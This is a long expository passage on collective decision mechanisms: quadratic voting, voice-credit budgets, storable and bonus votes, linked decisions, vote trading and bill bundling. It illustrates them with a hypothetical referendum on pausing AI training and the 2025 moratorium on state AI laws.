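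The pause proposal shows how large the effect can be. Suppose everyone knows that citizens on one side have stakes of $100 each and those on the other have stakes of $250 each. They don't know each side's size, but on average they expect the $100 side to make up 60 percent of citizens. The $250 side is the favourite because its expected total stake is larger. The $100 side should win only if its share exceeds 71.4 percent, the point where the two sides' total stakes are equal. But under Weyl's condition for a tie, the actual cut-off is 65.9 percent. At that share, each $100 citizen thinks a tie is 29 percent more likely than each $250 citizen does, which is just enough to offset the $100 side's smaller total.

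The table gives the cut-off under each rule. The inefficiency in the last column assumes that every share from 40 to 80 percent was equally likely beforehand.

| Rule | The $100 side wins if its share exceeds | Expected inefficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient choice | 71.4% | 0 |
| Quadratic voting | 65.9% | 2.8% |
| Majority rule | 50% | 43% |

The effect limits itself, because a side that became likely enough to win would no longer be the underdog. Weyl found no example in which the effect made quadratic voting more than 5 percent inefficient. In a version of the marriage referendum with unknown levels of support, he puts inefficiency at 4 percent for quadratic voting and 47 percent for majority rule.

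Majority rule does better if the two sides care equally. Suppose everyone voting on the pause proposal has a stake of $100, and one side is still expected to have 60 percent of the citizens. The efficient result is now for the larger side to win, which always happens under majority rule. Under quadratic voting, the expected majority would need 55 percent of the citizens to win, because its opponents would again be more inclined to believe the race is close. With the same range of possible shares, quadratic voting would be about 2.6 percent inefficient. In another of Weyl's examples, where stakes follow the symmetric bell curve of the normal distribution, majority rule is again fully efficient and quadratic voting is up to 2.2 percent inefficient.

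These symmetric cases may not be rare. Pivato (2014) showed that if people's utilities arise from certain plausible random processes, any rule that always elects an option able to beat every other in a majority vote will very probably pick the utilitarian outcome in a large population. With two options, majority rule is such a rule. Judging by these examples, quadratic voting loses a few percent of attainable welfare relative to majority rule if the worried and the eager care equally, but could gain ten times that if they don't.

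All of this depends on Weyl's conjecture that ties in a large electorate happen only at one value of the unknown quantity. The inefficiency should disappear as people learn more about the electorate, so he expects large polls to help. But polls can measure how many people are on each side much more easily than how much they care.

### Voters who misjudge their pivotality

People are bad at judging small probabilities, and in a large election q is extremely small. Weyl models this by multiplying each citizen's pivotality by a personal error that averages 1 across the electorate, has a standard deviation of s, and is unrelated to her stake. In an evenly matched electorate, expected inefficiency then approaches

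1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²))

as N grows. At s = 1 it is about 15 percent. This would happen, for instance, if half the citizens thought votes were useless and the other half thought them twice as useful as they are. A larger electorate does not help, because the true difference between the sides is itself a matter of luck here, and the errors add up as fast as it does.

Majority rule in an evenly matched electorate is about 10 percent inefficient if stakes are normally distributed. In the zero-average version of the marriage referendum it is about 24 percent inefficient, and with fat tails about 43 percent. By the formula, quadratic voting would be equally inefficient at s = 0.76, 1.64 and 7.1, respectively. (Weyl's text gives s as 57, 270 and 5,000 percent, but those are values of s².) Weyl considers values of s much above 1 implausible. So a quite believable amount of misjudgment makes majority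 rule the better method if stakes are normally distributed, but not if they are very unequal.

If one side is the clear favourite, voters' misjudgment of their own influence should help. The errors average out over many citizens, while the true difference between the sides grows with N. People also tend to overestimate small chances more than large ones, so ordinary voters buy more votes than they should, and it costs an extremist more to overturn the result. Weyl estimates how much someone must exaggerate her influence before she would spend $10 worth of effort to vote in a presidential election whose outcome is worth $5,000 to her. At that level of exaggeration, and with a tail exponent of 3, inefficiency would fall as N to the power −7/5 instead of −1/2.

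All these results require voters' errors to be unrelated to their stakes. If one side overestimates the influence of its votes by enough, it can win even though its total willingness to pay is smaller, and enlarging the electorate would not correct that. Weyl accepts that correlated errors would probably do lasting harm but considers them unrealistic. That seems too optimistic for a contested public question, because each campaign has an incentive to persuade its own supporters that the race is close.

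### If only those who care turn out

A society may not need a new voting rule to take account of intensity, because voting takes time and effort, and people who care more are more willing to vote. John Ledyard argued in 1984 that this alone could make ordinary voting efficient. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) reached the same conclusion for large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes effort. They found that the result holds even if nobody knows how the stakes are distributed, and that it doesn't hold for any supermajority rule.

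The argument closely resembles the one for quadratic voting. In a hypothetical electorate of a million citizens, 600,000 have stakes of $100 on one side and 400,000 have stakes of $250 on the other. Each would pay between $0 and $10 to avoid the trouble of voting, with the amounts spread evenly over that range and unrelated to people's stakes. If citizens believe that one vote adds a tenth of a percentage point to their side's chance of winning, voting is worth 10 cents to someone on the larger side and 25 cents to someone on the smaller side. People vote only if that is more than they would pay to avoid the trouble, so 1 percent of the larger side and 2.5 percent of the smaller side vote. The smaller side wins by 10,000 votes to 6,000, the same ratio as the two sides' total willingness to pay.

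The cost of turnout is also quadratic. If a share f of a group votes, it will be the members who mind voting least, and their inconvenience ranges from nothing to $10f. The average is $5f, so the cost per member of the whole group is 5f² dollars. Doubling turnout therefore quadruples the cost, just as doubling the number of votes bought does under quadratic voting.

But total turnout in this example is 1.6 percent. Weyl, following a doubt that Ledyard himself had raised, replies that the result needs turnout to fall towards zero in large electorates, and real turnout does not. If half the people on each side vote out of habit or duty, whatever their stakes, and the rest behave as before, the larger side gets 303,000 votes and the smaller side 205,000, so the outcome is the same as under plain majority rule. Krishna and Morgan (2015) set out conditions on values, costs and the number of voters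 under which a majority vote in a large electorate yields the utilitarian choice with probability one, and showed that without those conditions it may not.

Weyl argues that quadratic voting works better when people vote for reasons other than influence. In one of his models, citizens enjoy expressing themselves. If the enjoyment comes from each vote they buy, the effect is the same as when people misjudge their chance of being pivotal in an evenly matched electorate. If it comes from their share of all votes, inefficiency is at most about s²/(4√N), which is 0.25% for s = 1 in a town of 10,000.

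Both versions, however, assume that the pleasure of voting grows in proportion to a person's stake, apart from random variation, and it may not. In theory, each person in the electorate of 10,000 with a clear favourite would buy around a hundredth of a vote for less than a cent. If they all bought one more vote for $1 because they felt that a citizen should, these habitual votes would far outnumber the calculated ones, and the side with more people would win. The habits that undermine Ledyard's argument would then undermine quadratic voting too. Weyl mentions in a footnote that quadratic voting similarly behaves more like majority rule if people overestimate their chance of deciding the outcome until they pay for a better estimate.

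A rule might also improve on majority voting without relying on squared prices or the effort of voting. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) constructs an electorate in which two voters have higher stakes than the rest. Among rules that pass a proposal when it gets a fixed number of yes votes, unanimity is the best for that electorate. The paper proves that a different rule does better while still treating all voters alike and keeping honesty an equilibrium.

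### Stakes as large as extinction

In a referendum on a pause, some voters may believe that human survival depends on the result, and others may expect faster progress to save their own lives. Their stakes are far larger than any in the marriage referendum, and Lalley and Weyl note that their results depend critically on the shape of the distribution of stakes near its limits.

The premise of an upper limit still holds in one respect, because nobody can give up more money than she has, but the limit is then the largest fortune in the electorate. If somebody on the losing side would pay $10 billion and the average stake is $40, Weyl's rough formula puts inefficiency at 250 million divided by N, the number of voters. With 150 million voters, the result is above 1, the highest value inefficiency can take, so the formula gives no reason to expect an efficient outcome.

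The theorem also requires voters to know how large a stake anyone might have, so it covers extreme voters only if the rest of the electorate expects them. In the electorate of 10,000, the favourite's lead was 20 votes because everyone knew that no opponent had a stake above $400. Suppose instead that one opponent had a stake of $1,000 and nobody expected it. She could buy the result for slightly more than $400, and the others would lose an outcome worth about $400,000 more to them in total than the alternative. If they had known that stakes of $1,000 were possible, they would have bought enough votes to lead by about 32.

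A large group with very high stakes is less of a problem for efficiency than a single unexpected person with such stakes. If one citizen in a hundred would pay $50,000 for a pause, that adds $500 to the average stake, which is more than most other citizens would pay for any outcome. The pause would then probably win, and its victory would be efficient in terms of willingness to pay, whether or not the group's fears were justified.

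The theory is harder to apply to someone who would give all her savings for even a slight improvement in the odds. She spends everything she has on votes instead of weighing qu against the price of the next one. The number of votes she casts is therefore the square root of her savings, so she casts 100 votes if she has $10,000 and 1,000 if she has $1 million.

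## Spreading a fixed budget of votes over many questions

An organiser can keep richer citizens from buying more votes by giving every voter an equal budget of voice credits, which have no use outside the ballot. As in quadratic voting with dollars, casting *n* votes on a question takes *n*² credits. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, attribute the idea of equal budgets to Posner and Stephanopoulos, who proposed in 2017 that citizens divide their credits among several yes-or-no referendums.

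Credits show how strongly voters feel only if the ballot has several questions. In a vote on the pause alone, everyone would spend the whole budget, because leftover credits would have no other use, and the result would be the same as under majority rule. If the ballot also covers schools and taxes, a voter who spends a credit on the pause gives up some influence over those.

### The best way to split the credits

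Suppose a voter has B credits. On question j she has a stake of u_j and a pivotality of q_j, so casting v_j votes there is worth q_j u_j v_j to her. The next vote on that question costs 2v_j credits, so each credit she adds to it brings her q_j u_j/(2v_j). If a credit brings more on one question than on another, she should move credits to the first until the two are equal. At the best split, this return is the same number, λ, on every question, and therefore

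v_j = q_j u_j/(2λ).

Her votes on each question are proportional to her stake times her pivotality. The squares of her votes have to add up to B, which fixes the scale:

v_j = √B × q_j u_j / √((q_1 u_1)² + (q_2 u_2)² + … + (q_k u_k)²).

Suppose a voter has 100 credits and would pay $300 to win on a school closure and $400 to win on the AI pause. If a vote is equally likely to decide either question, she casts six votes on the school and eight on the pause, using 36 and 64 credits. A neighbour who would pay only $3 and $4 casts the same votes.

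When people pay in dollars, λ is 1 for everybody, because the last dollar a voter spends must bring her a dollar's worth of influence. With credits, λ is the value of one more credit to a voter, and it is a hundred times higher for the first voter than for her neighbour. The side with the larger sum of stakes wins a question, after we divide each person's stake by her own λ. The organiser can therefore learn from a voter's votes how her causes compare with one another, but not how her total stake compares with anybody else's.

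If λ were the same for everyone, voting with credits would select the option with the larger total willingness to pay. λ is roughly the same for everyone when a ballot has many unrelated questions and everyone's stakes come from the same distribution, because the differences between people average out. They don't average out if some people have more at stake than others on nearly every question.

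Georgescu and colleagues argue that results for money also hold for credits in a large enough electorate, because each voter would then want to spend so little that any budget would cover it. But under their own definition, unspent credits are worth nothing to a voter, so she has reason to use them all, however large the electorate is.

Beliefs about pivotality also matter more with a fixed budget than when voters pay with money, where a q that everyone shares cancels out. Suppose a voter cares equally about four questions but thinks a vote on the pause is half as likely to change the result as a vote on any of the others. She casts 2.8 votes on the pause instead of five. Someone who cares only about the pause still casts ten, so single-issue voters benefit if people generally believe the result is already decided.

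### The pause proposal with 100 credits

Each of the 100 citizens now has 100 credits to spend across the pause and three other questions, and any vote is equally likely to be decisive on any question. Each of the sixty has $100 at stake on every question, so she spends 25 credits on each to cast five votes, which gives her side 300 votes on the pause. Each of the forty has $250 at stake on the pause, as before. The result depends on how much the forty care about the other three questions.

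| Stake of each of the forty in each other question | Votes each casts on the pause | Total for the forty | Total for the sixty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 400 | 300 | The forty |
| $100 | 8.2 | 329 | 300 | The forty |
| About $127 | 7.5 | 300 | 300 | Tie |
| $250 | 5 | 200 | 300 | The sixty |

Each person's stake in the pause is the same in every row. In the last row, each of the forty cares two and a half times as much as each of the sixty about all four questions, yet people in both groups get five votes on each question. If they paid for votes in dollars, the forty would win the vote on the pause in every row.

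The opposite error is also possible. If the sixty would pay only $1 each to win on the pause but cared about nothing else on the ballot, they would have no other use for their credits. They would each cast ten votes on the pause, just as they would if they felt strongly about it, and win by at least 600 to 400.

Equal budgets may still be fair in another sense. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) describes a procedure in which people spend tokens to cover the loss their preferences impose on others, much as they pay money under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. If the procedure converges, everyone who could still want more has used up the same budget, so they all impose the same loss on others, as measured in tokens. This treats people equally, but it is a different aim from maximising total willingness to pay.

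### Who writes the ballot

Votes on the pause depend on what else is on the ballot, so whoever chooses the other questions can affect the result. Suppose the forty care only about the pause and would win 400 to 300. An official who prefers the other side could replace one of the dull questions with a proposal to close a hospital that the forty use, which each of them would pay $250 to stop. Each of the forty would then cast about seven votes on the pause and seven on the hospital, and they would lose the vote on the pause 283 to 300. An official on the side of the forty could add questions that the sixty care about.

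Casella, Turban and Wawro (2015), in *Storable Votes and Judicial Nominations in the U.S. Senate*, estimated how much power this gives to whoever sets the agenda. They simulated a Senate in which a majority of 55 and a minority of 45 vote on judicial nominees five at a time. Each senator has five votes and can spread them over the nominees or put them all on one. In the case they consider most realistic, the minority gets its way on about 35 percent of nominees if nobody manipulates the list.

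A president can do better by adding a decoy, a nominee so objectionable to the other party that its senators waste their votes on defeating him. With decoys, a president from the majority party can hold the minority to 20 percent of nominees or fewer, and a president from the minority party can get up to 60 percent confirmed. The trick works only if the president makes the rest of the list moderate enough to be fairly acceptable to the other party, since its senators would otherwise save some votes to use against those nominees.

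Either side could use the same tactic on the pause proposal. Supporters of the pause could add a proposal for a ten-year ban on training, so that opponents spend credits against it and have fewer left for the pause vote. Opponents could draw credits from supporters in the same way by proposing to repeal every existing safety rule.

### Storing votes

The senators in that simulation use a version of storable votes, which Casella (2005) proposed in *Storable votes* for committees that meet regularly. She had the European Union in mind, and thought that a country should have more weight when a decision threatens one of its fundamental interests, but should give up some weight on other decisions in return. Her example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which meets every month to decide whether to change interest rates. Each member would receive one vote per meeting and could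 save it, so a member who abstained at the first meeting could cast up to two votes at the second.

Casella explains the logic using an example with two voters and two meetings. Each voter's stake at each meeting is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and she learns it only at the meeting. The two are as likely to disagree as to agree. If both cast the same number of votes, each has a 75 percent chance of getting her way, because they agree half the time and toss a coin otherwise. A voter who casts more votes than the other always gets her way, and one who casts fewer gets her way only when they agree.

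Casting her vote at the first meeting raises a voter's chance of success there by 25 percentage points and lowers her chance at the second meeting by the same amount, whatever the other voter does. She should therefore vote at the first meeting if her stake in it is above $50, the average stake she can expect at the second.

If she gains her stake when she gets her way and nothing otherwise, she can expect to gain $78.13 over the two meetings, compared with $75 under ordinary voting. Always choosing the side with the larger stake would give her $83.33, so storing votes closes three-eighths of the gap. Casella shows that any cut-off between the lowest and highest stakes improves on ordinary voting, even if the other voter uses a different one, as long as both meetings count equally.

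Casella proves that storable votes raise expected welfare for two voters over any number of meetings. She found counterexamples with more voters, but her analysis suggests that welfare still rises if the committee is large enough, the series of meetings is long enough, or preferences are not too polarised. In *Qualitative voting*, Hortala-Vallve (2006) independently proposed a very similar scheme, in which voters distribute a fixed number of votes over issues that are all considered at the same time. He shows that this scheme is optimal for two voters and two issues when every intensity is equally likely.

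Casella assumes that each member's stakes are independent of other members' stakes and of that member's own stakes at earlier meetings, which she admits is not ideal. This assumption would poorly describe votes on AI, because most people who are worried this year will still be worried next year. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, study the opposite case, in which two groups disagree about everything. In their example, 55 citizens face 45 on three issues. Each member of the larger group values winning the three issues at 3, 2 and 1, and each member of the smaller group values winning them at 1, 2 and 3. Under majority rule the larger group wins all three, even the last, on which it has 55 units at stake and the smaller group has 135.

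Suppose every citizen receives three votes to spread over the issues. If the 45 put all their votes on the last issue, they cast 135 votes there. The 55 have 165 votes in total, so they can outvote the 45 only by leaving 29 votes or fewer for the two issues they care about more. The minority therefore tends to win when it cares a great deal and the majority does not, and this raises total value in most of the cases that Casella and her co-authors study.

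### A single bonus vote

Casella and Andrew Gelman designed a simpler version for referendums. Each citizen has one regular vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them. If all forty use their bonus votes on the pause proposal, they have 80 votes. The sixty have 60, plus one for each of them who also uses a bonus vote there. The forty win if fewer than 20 of the sixty do so, and tie if exactly 20 do.

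The organiser can also make the bonus vote worth more or less than a regular one. If it is worth half a regular vote, the forty have 60 votes between them and can at best tie. If it is worth θ regular votes, a minority needs more than 1/(2 + θ) of the voters to beat a majority that uses its bonus votes elsewhere. That threshold is a third when a bonus vote is worth the same as a regular one.

The organiser can learn from a bonus vote which proposal a voter cares about most, but not by how much. If each of the forty would pay $250 to win on the pause and $260 to win on a hospital closure, they would probably all use their bonus votes on the hospital closure and lose the vote on the pause by 60 to 40.

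Bonus votes also have a drawback. A voter gains influence over the proposal where she uses her bonus vote, but she loses some over the rest because other people's bonus votes make her regular vote less likely to matter. She benefits overall only if her most important proposal matters sufficiently more to her than the average one. Casella and Gelman work out what this condition implies when supporters and opponents are equal in number and care equally on average.

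If intensities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best value for a bonus vote is exactly one regular vote, however many proposals there are. The benefit is greatest with three proposals, when the bonus vote adds 6 percent to what majority rule gains over tossing a coin. Voters are worse off than under majority rule if the bonus vote is worth more than six regular votes with two proposals, or more than three with five proposals.

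The bonus vote should be worth less if people care strongly about most proposals on the ballot, since their top priority then stands out less. In a case where nearly 45 percent of voters would call any given proposal very important, the best value is half a regular vote. But if nobody knows beforehand how many people support each proposal and neither side is the favourite, a bonus vote of any value improves on majority rule.

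The benefits are much larger if one side cares more. Suppose voters split evenly on every proposal on the ballot, with average stakes of $250 among supporters and $100 among opponents. In a large electorate, majority rule is then no better than a coin toss. But if supporters are more likely than opponents to use their bonus votes on any given proposal, they almost always win, and the expected value of each decision rises by 43 percent.

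A higher average stake does not guarantee this. Casella and Gelman show that it is enough if, for any given amount, more supporters than opponents have stakes above it. If supporters all care moderately, while opponents either hardly care or care enormously, the opponents may use more of the bonus votes and win even with a lower average stake. In simulations, Casella and Gelman found few cases like this, and none with only two proposals on the ballot.

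Giving people more bonus votes does not necessarily reveal more about their preferences. For ballots of three or more proposals, Casella and Gelman describe conditions under which voters with several bonus votes cast them all on their top priority. Hylland and Zeckhauser had found the same problem with points that convert to influence at a constant rate, and it would also affect storable votes in a large electorate. Voice credits avoid this problem because casting votes on a question requires credits equal to the square of the number of votes.

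An organiser can also bar voters from putting more than one bonus vote on the same proposal. Casella and Gelman consider this rule with bonus votes worth one, two, three and so on, so that each voter in effect ranks the proposals. If intensities are spread evenly, the improvement over majority rule is 8 percent with three proposals and 11 percent with five, and it approaches 15 percent as the number of proposals grows.

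### Linking many decisions

Ranking proposals is a special case of a more general method. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) illustrates it with two people and a series of yes-or-no questions. On each question, a person's stake is $1 or $2, for or against, with all four possibilities equally likely. With only one question, anyone with a $1 stake would claim $2, so the organiser could do no better than count votes and toss a coin after a tie.

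With 100 questions, the organiser can set quotas. Each person has to claim a $2 stake in favour on exactly 25 questions, a $1 stake in favour on another 25, a $2 stake against on another 25, and a $1 stake against on the remaining 25. The organiser then decides every question as if the claims were true. Someone who claims $2 on a question worth $1 to her uses up a claim she needs for a question worth $2, so exaggerating does not help her.

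She will rarely have exactly 25 questions of each kind, so the quotas force her to misstate some of her stakes, about 15 percent of them with 20 questions and about 7 percent with 100. Jackson and Sonnenschein find that the loss of efficiency is of order 1/√K, where K is the number of questions, so halving it takes roughly four times as many questions.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove that, as the number of questions K grows, quotas of this kind come as close as we like to any decision rule that is Pareto efficient in expectation, meaning that no other rule would leave somebody better off on average and nobody worse off. Choosing the side with the larger total willingness to pay is one such rule. A person who is as truthful as the quotas allow can get nearly the benefit she would expect under the rule, whatever the others do. If there are more than two people, the organiser also has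 to check whether any group's claims fit together suspiciously well, and replace them with random ones if they do. The gains from forming a coalition then disappear as K grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later corrected a bound in the paper's definition of truthfulness and confirmed that the theorem holds with a looser one.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. A person's stakes must be independent across questions and independent of other people's stakes, and her benefit from one decision cannot depend on the outcome of another. Her stakes on all the questions must also come from the same distribution.

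Above all, the organiser has to know each person's distribution to set that person's quotas. If she knew that the forty typically have two and a half times as much at stake as the sixty, she could let them claim larger amounts. If she did not know this and gave everyone the same quotas, the claims would not reflect the difference, just as votes do not reflect it when everyone has equal credits. Linking decisions can show which questions matter most to each person, but the organiser needs another source of information to compare one person's stakes with another's.

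### Saving votes for later years

Suppose citizens vote every year for three years on whether to have a pause that year, using storable votes and receiving one vote each year. Each of the forty expects to have $100 at stake in each of the first two years and $250 in the third, when companies plan to train a much larger model. The forty save their votes for the third year, while the sixty cast theirs every year.

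| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of each of the sixty | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Stake of each of the forty | $100 | $100 | $250 |
| Votes cast by the sixty | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Votes cast by the forty | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Winner | The sixty | The sixty | The forty |

The side with more at stake wins each year's decision. The winners' stakes total $22,000 over the three years, compared with $18,000 under majority rule, where the sixty would win every time.

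If the sixty knew that the forty would save all their votes for the third year, they could win all three years by casting 30 votes, then 29, then 121. But the forty could respond by casting 40 votes in the first year and winning it. Each side therefore has reason to vote unpredictably, and the side with the larger total stake won't always win.

Citizens who can save votes should also hold back in the early years. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) studies a committee that votes on a series of proposals and in which each member has one bonus vote. Suppose citizens had one bonus vote to use in any of five yearly votes on the pause, and that each person's stake each year was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $400. If a vote is equally likely to matter in all five years, a citizen should use her bonus vote in the first year only if her stake is above $297. The cut-off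 falls to $278 in the second year, $250 in the third and $200 in the fourth.

Waiting can be a serious mistake if an early decision is irreversible. Suppose a win for the sixty in the first year would also settle the next two years in their favour, while a win for the forty would leave later years open. If the forty are the worried voters, the irreversible step might be releasing a model that anyone can copy. If they are the eager voters, it might be a pause that causes the only team working on a treatment to break up for good.

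The first vote now has much larger stakes than the table shows. If the forty lose it, each of them loses $100 that year and the $250 she could have won in the third. For each of the sixty, the same vote is worth $100 that year and another $100 in the third, since they win the second year either way. The forty should win the first vote, because it is worth $14,000 to them in total and $12,000 to the sixty. But if they save their votes as before, they lose it, and the saved votes become useless.

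Even if the forty see the danger, each of them has only one vote in the first year, so they lose by 60 to 40. Casella does not let members borrow votes from future meetings and finds this restriction makes little difference to her results. But in her model, losing one decision never affects the next.

Giving everyone all three votes at the start would not solve the problem either. If the sixty still cast 60 votes a year, the forty have to win in both the first and third years to protect the same interest. That takes 61 votes each time, or 122 in total, and they have only 120.

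The votes are also no longer separate questions. Casella and Gelman point out that if people's preferences on one proposal depend on the outcome of another, voters face a single choice among all the combinations of outcomes. Here there are five. Either the sixty win the first year, which settles everything, or the forty win it and the next two years can go any of four ways. A series of yes-or-no votes gives people no way to say how much they value keeping the later years open.

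If everyone recognised the first vote as decisive, both sides might spend their whole budgets on it. With 100 credits, each person could cast ten votes, so the sixty would win by 600 to 400, as they would under majority rule. Similarly, in the simulated Senate, the larger party tends to win when both parties care most about the same nominees.

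## Trading votes: logrolling and markets for votes

Storable votes and voice credits let a citizen shift influence from one question to another on her own. In logrolling, she does this through a deal with another voter. She votes the other's way on a question she cares little about, and in return the other votes her way on a question she cares about more. Voters can trade explicitly, by exchanging support on separate votes, or implicitly, by combining several proposals into one bill that passes or fails as a whole.

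James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made logrolling central to their analysis of majority voting in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who trade votes give them up on issues where they have little at stake and gain them on issues where they have a lot, so the intensity of their preferences affects the result without any change to the ballot. Buchanan and Tullock expected this to leave voters better off. A trade benefits the people who make it, but its effect on the outcome also reaches voters who took no part in it.

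### Three legislators and two bills

Suppose three legislators vote on two bills, which would bring them these gains and losses.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill X | +5 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Bill Y | −2 | +5 | −4 | −1 |
| Both bills | +3 | +3 | −8 | −2 |

Without a trade, each bill fails by two votes to one. But if A votes for Y and B votes for X in return, both bills pass by two to one. A and B each gain 3 and C loses 8, so total welfare falls by 2.

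If C would lose only 1 on each bill, the same trade would raise total welfare by 4. A and B would still gain 3 each, so they would have the same reasons to trade, and the vote counts would be the same. An observer who saw only the deal and the votes could not tell whether the trade had done more harm than good.

C can try to break up the deal by offering to vote for X if A votes against Y. Only X would then pass, so A would get 5 instead of 3 and C would lose 4 instead of 8. But B and C would both do better if C then voted against X. That would defeat both bills, and A and B could make their deal again. C could instead pay A and B to call off the deal. When she stands to lose 8, she could pay them 3.50 each and still be better off. When she stands to lose only 2, she would not pay enough to change their minds.

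A deal on the pause proposal would involve many more people, because the forty are 11 votes short of a majority. Suppose 11 of the sixty live near a hospital that the government plans to close, and each would pay $300 to keep it open. Keeping it would cost each of the forty $10. If the 11 switch sides on the pause and the forty vote for the hospital, both proposals win by 51 votes to 49. Each of the 11 gains $200 overall, and each of the forty gains $240. The other 49 lose $100 each on the pause and must also help pay for the hospital. The deal raises total value by $6,410 if the hospital costs each of them $10, but lowers it by $450 if the hospital costs each of them $150.

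Citizens who vote in secret cannot check whether others have kept their word. Legislators usually vote in public, but they can still break promises. If the vote on X comes first and B supports it, A can then vote against Y and gain 5 instead of 3. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews research on why people might keep such deals. Legislators who will face each other again have reason to keep their promises if they are patient enough, and some people return favours anyway. In laboratory experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, people cooperated only partly, and they approved earlier issues more often than later ones.

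### The paradox of vote trading

In the example, the traders gain at C's expense. William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that a series of such trades can leave everyone worse off, including the traders. In their example, which Casella and Macé reproduce, three voters face six proposals. Each proposal gives one voter a loss of 4 and the other two gains of 2 and 3. Each voter opposes two proposals. Without trading, all six pass by two votes to one, and each voter has a net gain of 2.

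Voters 2 and 3 each oppose a proposal that the other values at only 2. They swap votes and defeat both, so each avoids a loss of 4 and gives up a gain of 2. Voter 1, who valued each proposal at 3, loses 6. The other two pairs can then make similar trades.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
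| After 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each voter gains 2 from each of her two trades and loses 6 from the trade the other two make without her. Refusing to trade would not protect her. If voter 1 had stayed out while the other two traded, she would have ended with −4 instead of zero.

Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook ran an experiment on this in 1980. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) reports that McKelvey and Ordeshook concluded that such losses occur in the laboratory as well as in theory.

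Riker and Brams also noticed that a trade benefits both people at once only if each hands over a vote that changes a result. A strong preference is therefore not enough to make someone a useful trading partner. One of the forty acting alone has nothing to trade on a question her side is losing by 20 votes, because her vote can't change the result.

### Where trading ends

Each trade changes which votes are decisive, so it can lead to new trades. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, asked whether trading ever ends. In their model, each vote is a ballot marked with the name of a proposal, and people can hand ballots to one another in any combination. A group of any size trades if every member would strictly prefer the new result, assuming voting took place immediately afterwards. The allocation of ballots is stable when no group can make such a trade.

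They prove that, for any number of voters and proposals, at least one finite series of trades leads to a stable allocation. Other series can cycle forever. But if every profitable trade has some chance of being the next one, trading eventually reaches a stable allocation with probability one.

The reason is easiest to see when people trade in pairs and exchange only votes that change results. Each person then trades a vote on one proposal for a vote on another that she cares about more. She can do this only a limited number of times, so trading has to stop.

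If groups of any size can trade, a stable outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. If another outcome were better for everyone, the whole committee could reach it by trading. At the end of Riker and Brams's example, no pair can gain from another trade, but all three voters together would gain by undoing all their trades.

Pareto optimality does not guarantee that total welfare rises. After A and B trade, A holds two ballots on X and B holds two on Y. Two ballots are enough to pass a bill, so C can no longer break up the deal. No group can make another profitable trade, and any other outcome would leave A or B worse off, so the result is stable and Pareto optimal whether C loses 8 or 2. Casella and Palfrey's theory uses only the order in which each voter ranks the possible outcomes, and C's ranking is the same in both cases.

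Tullock had claimed that trading votes would lead to the Condorcet winner, the outcome that a majority prefers to each of the others, whenever one exists. Rolla Edward Park showed in 1967 that only the outcome of voting without trades can be the Condorcet winner. If a trade causes a proposal to be decided against the wishes of a majority, that majority would prefer the outcome in which only that decision is reversed. Trading can therefore lead away from a Condorcet winner, though it may later lead back. Casella and Palfrey show that trading ends at the Condorcet winner, if one exists, when there are only three voters or two proposals, but may not when there are more of both.

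The three-legislator example has no Condorcet winner. One majority prefers passing both bills to passing neither, another prefers passing X alone to passing both, and a third majority prefers passing neither to passing X alone.

Casella and Palfrey (2021), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested a version of the theory with pairs of traders in the laboratory. Trading ended in a stable allocation of votes more than two-thirds of the time, and on average the participants predicted to collect votes did so. The individual trades fitted the theory less well. In many of them, participants gathered extra votes on the proposals they cared about most, even though those votes changed no result. Casella and Macé suggest that they may have been protecting themselves against later trades.

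More foresight does not necessarily improve the results. Under one definition of far-sighted trading that Casella and Macé discuss, a stable allocation may be unreachable, and trading can never end at the Condorcet winner.

### Putting the trade in one bill

If X and Y are in the same bill, neither A nor B has to trust the other. Each gains 3 from the combined bill, and they pass it over C's opposition. But whoever writes the bill can exploit those gains by adding a clause that all three legislators would reject on its own. If the clause leaves each legislator 2 worse off, A and B still come out 1 ahead and vote for the bill. In the version where C loses only 1 on each bill, this clause turns a total gain of 4 into a total loss of 2.

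An agenda setter can do even more if she can split proposals as well as combine them. Casella and Macé describe an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three proposals, each of which gives one legislator a gain of 3 and each of the other two a loss of 2. All three fail in separate votes. They also fail as a single package, because each legislator would lose 1. The agenda setter cuts every proposal in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Each bill gives two legislators a gain of 0.5 and the third a loss of 2, so all three pass by two to one. Together, the bills enact every proposal in full and leave each legislator 1 worse off.

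### The moratorium on state AI laws

Many US states have passed their own AI laws, and technology companies fear that conflicting rules will slow the industry's growth. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on such laws put it into the federal budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts, and the bill became law without it.

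An unpopular provision can pass as part of a larger bill if legislators have to accept or reject the whole bill. The moratorium lost this protection when senators voted on it separately. How well bundling works therefore depends on the rules for amendments as well as on who writes the bill.

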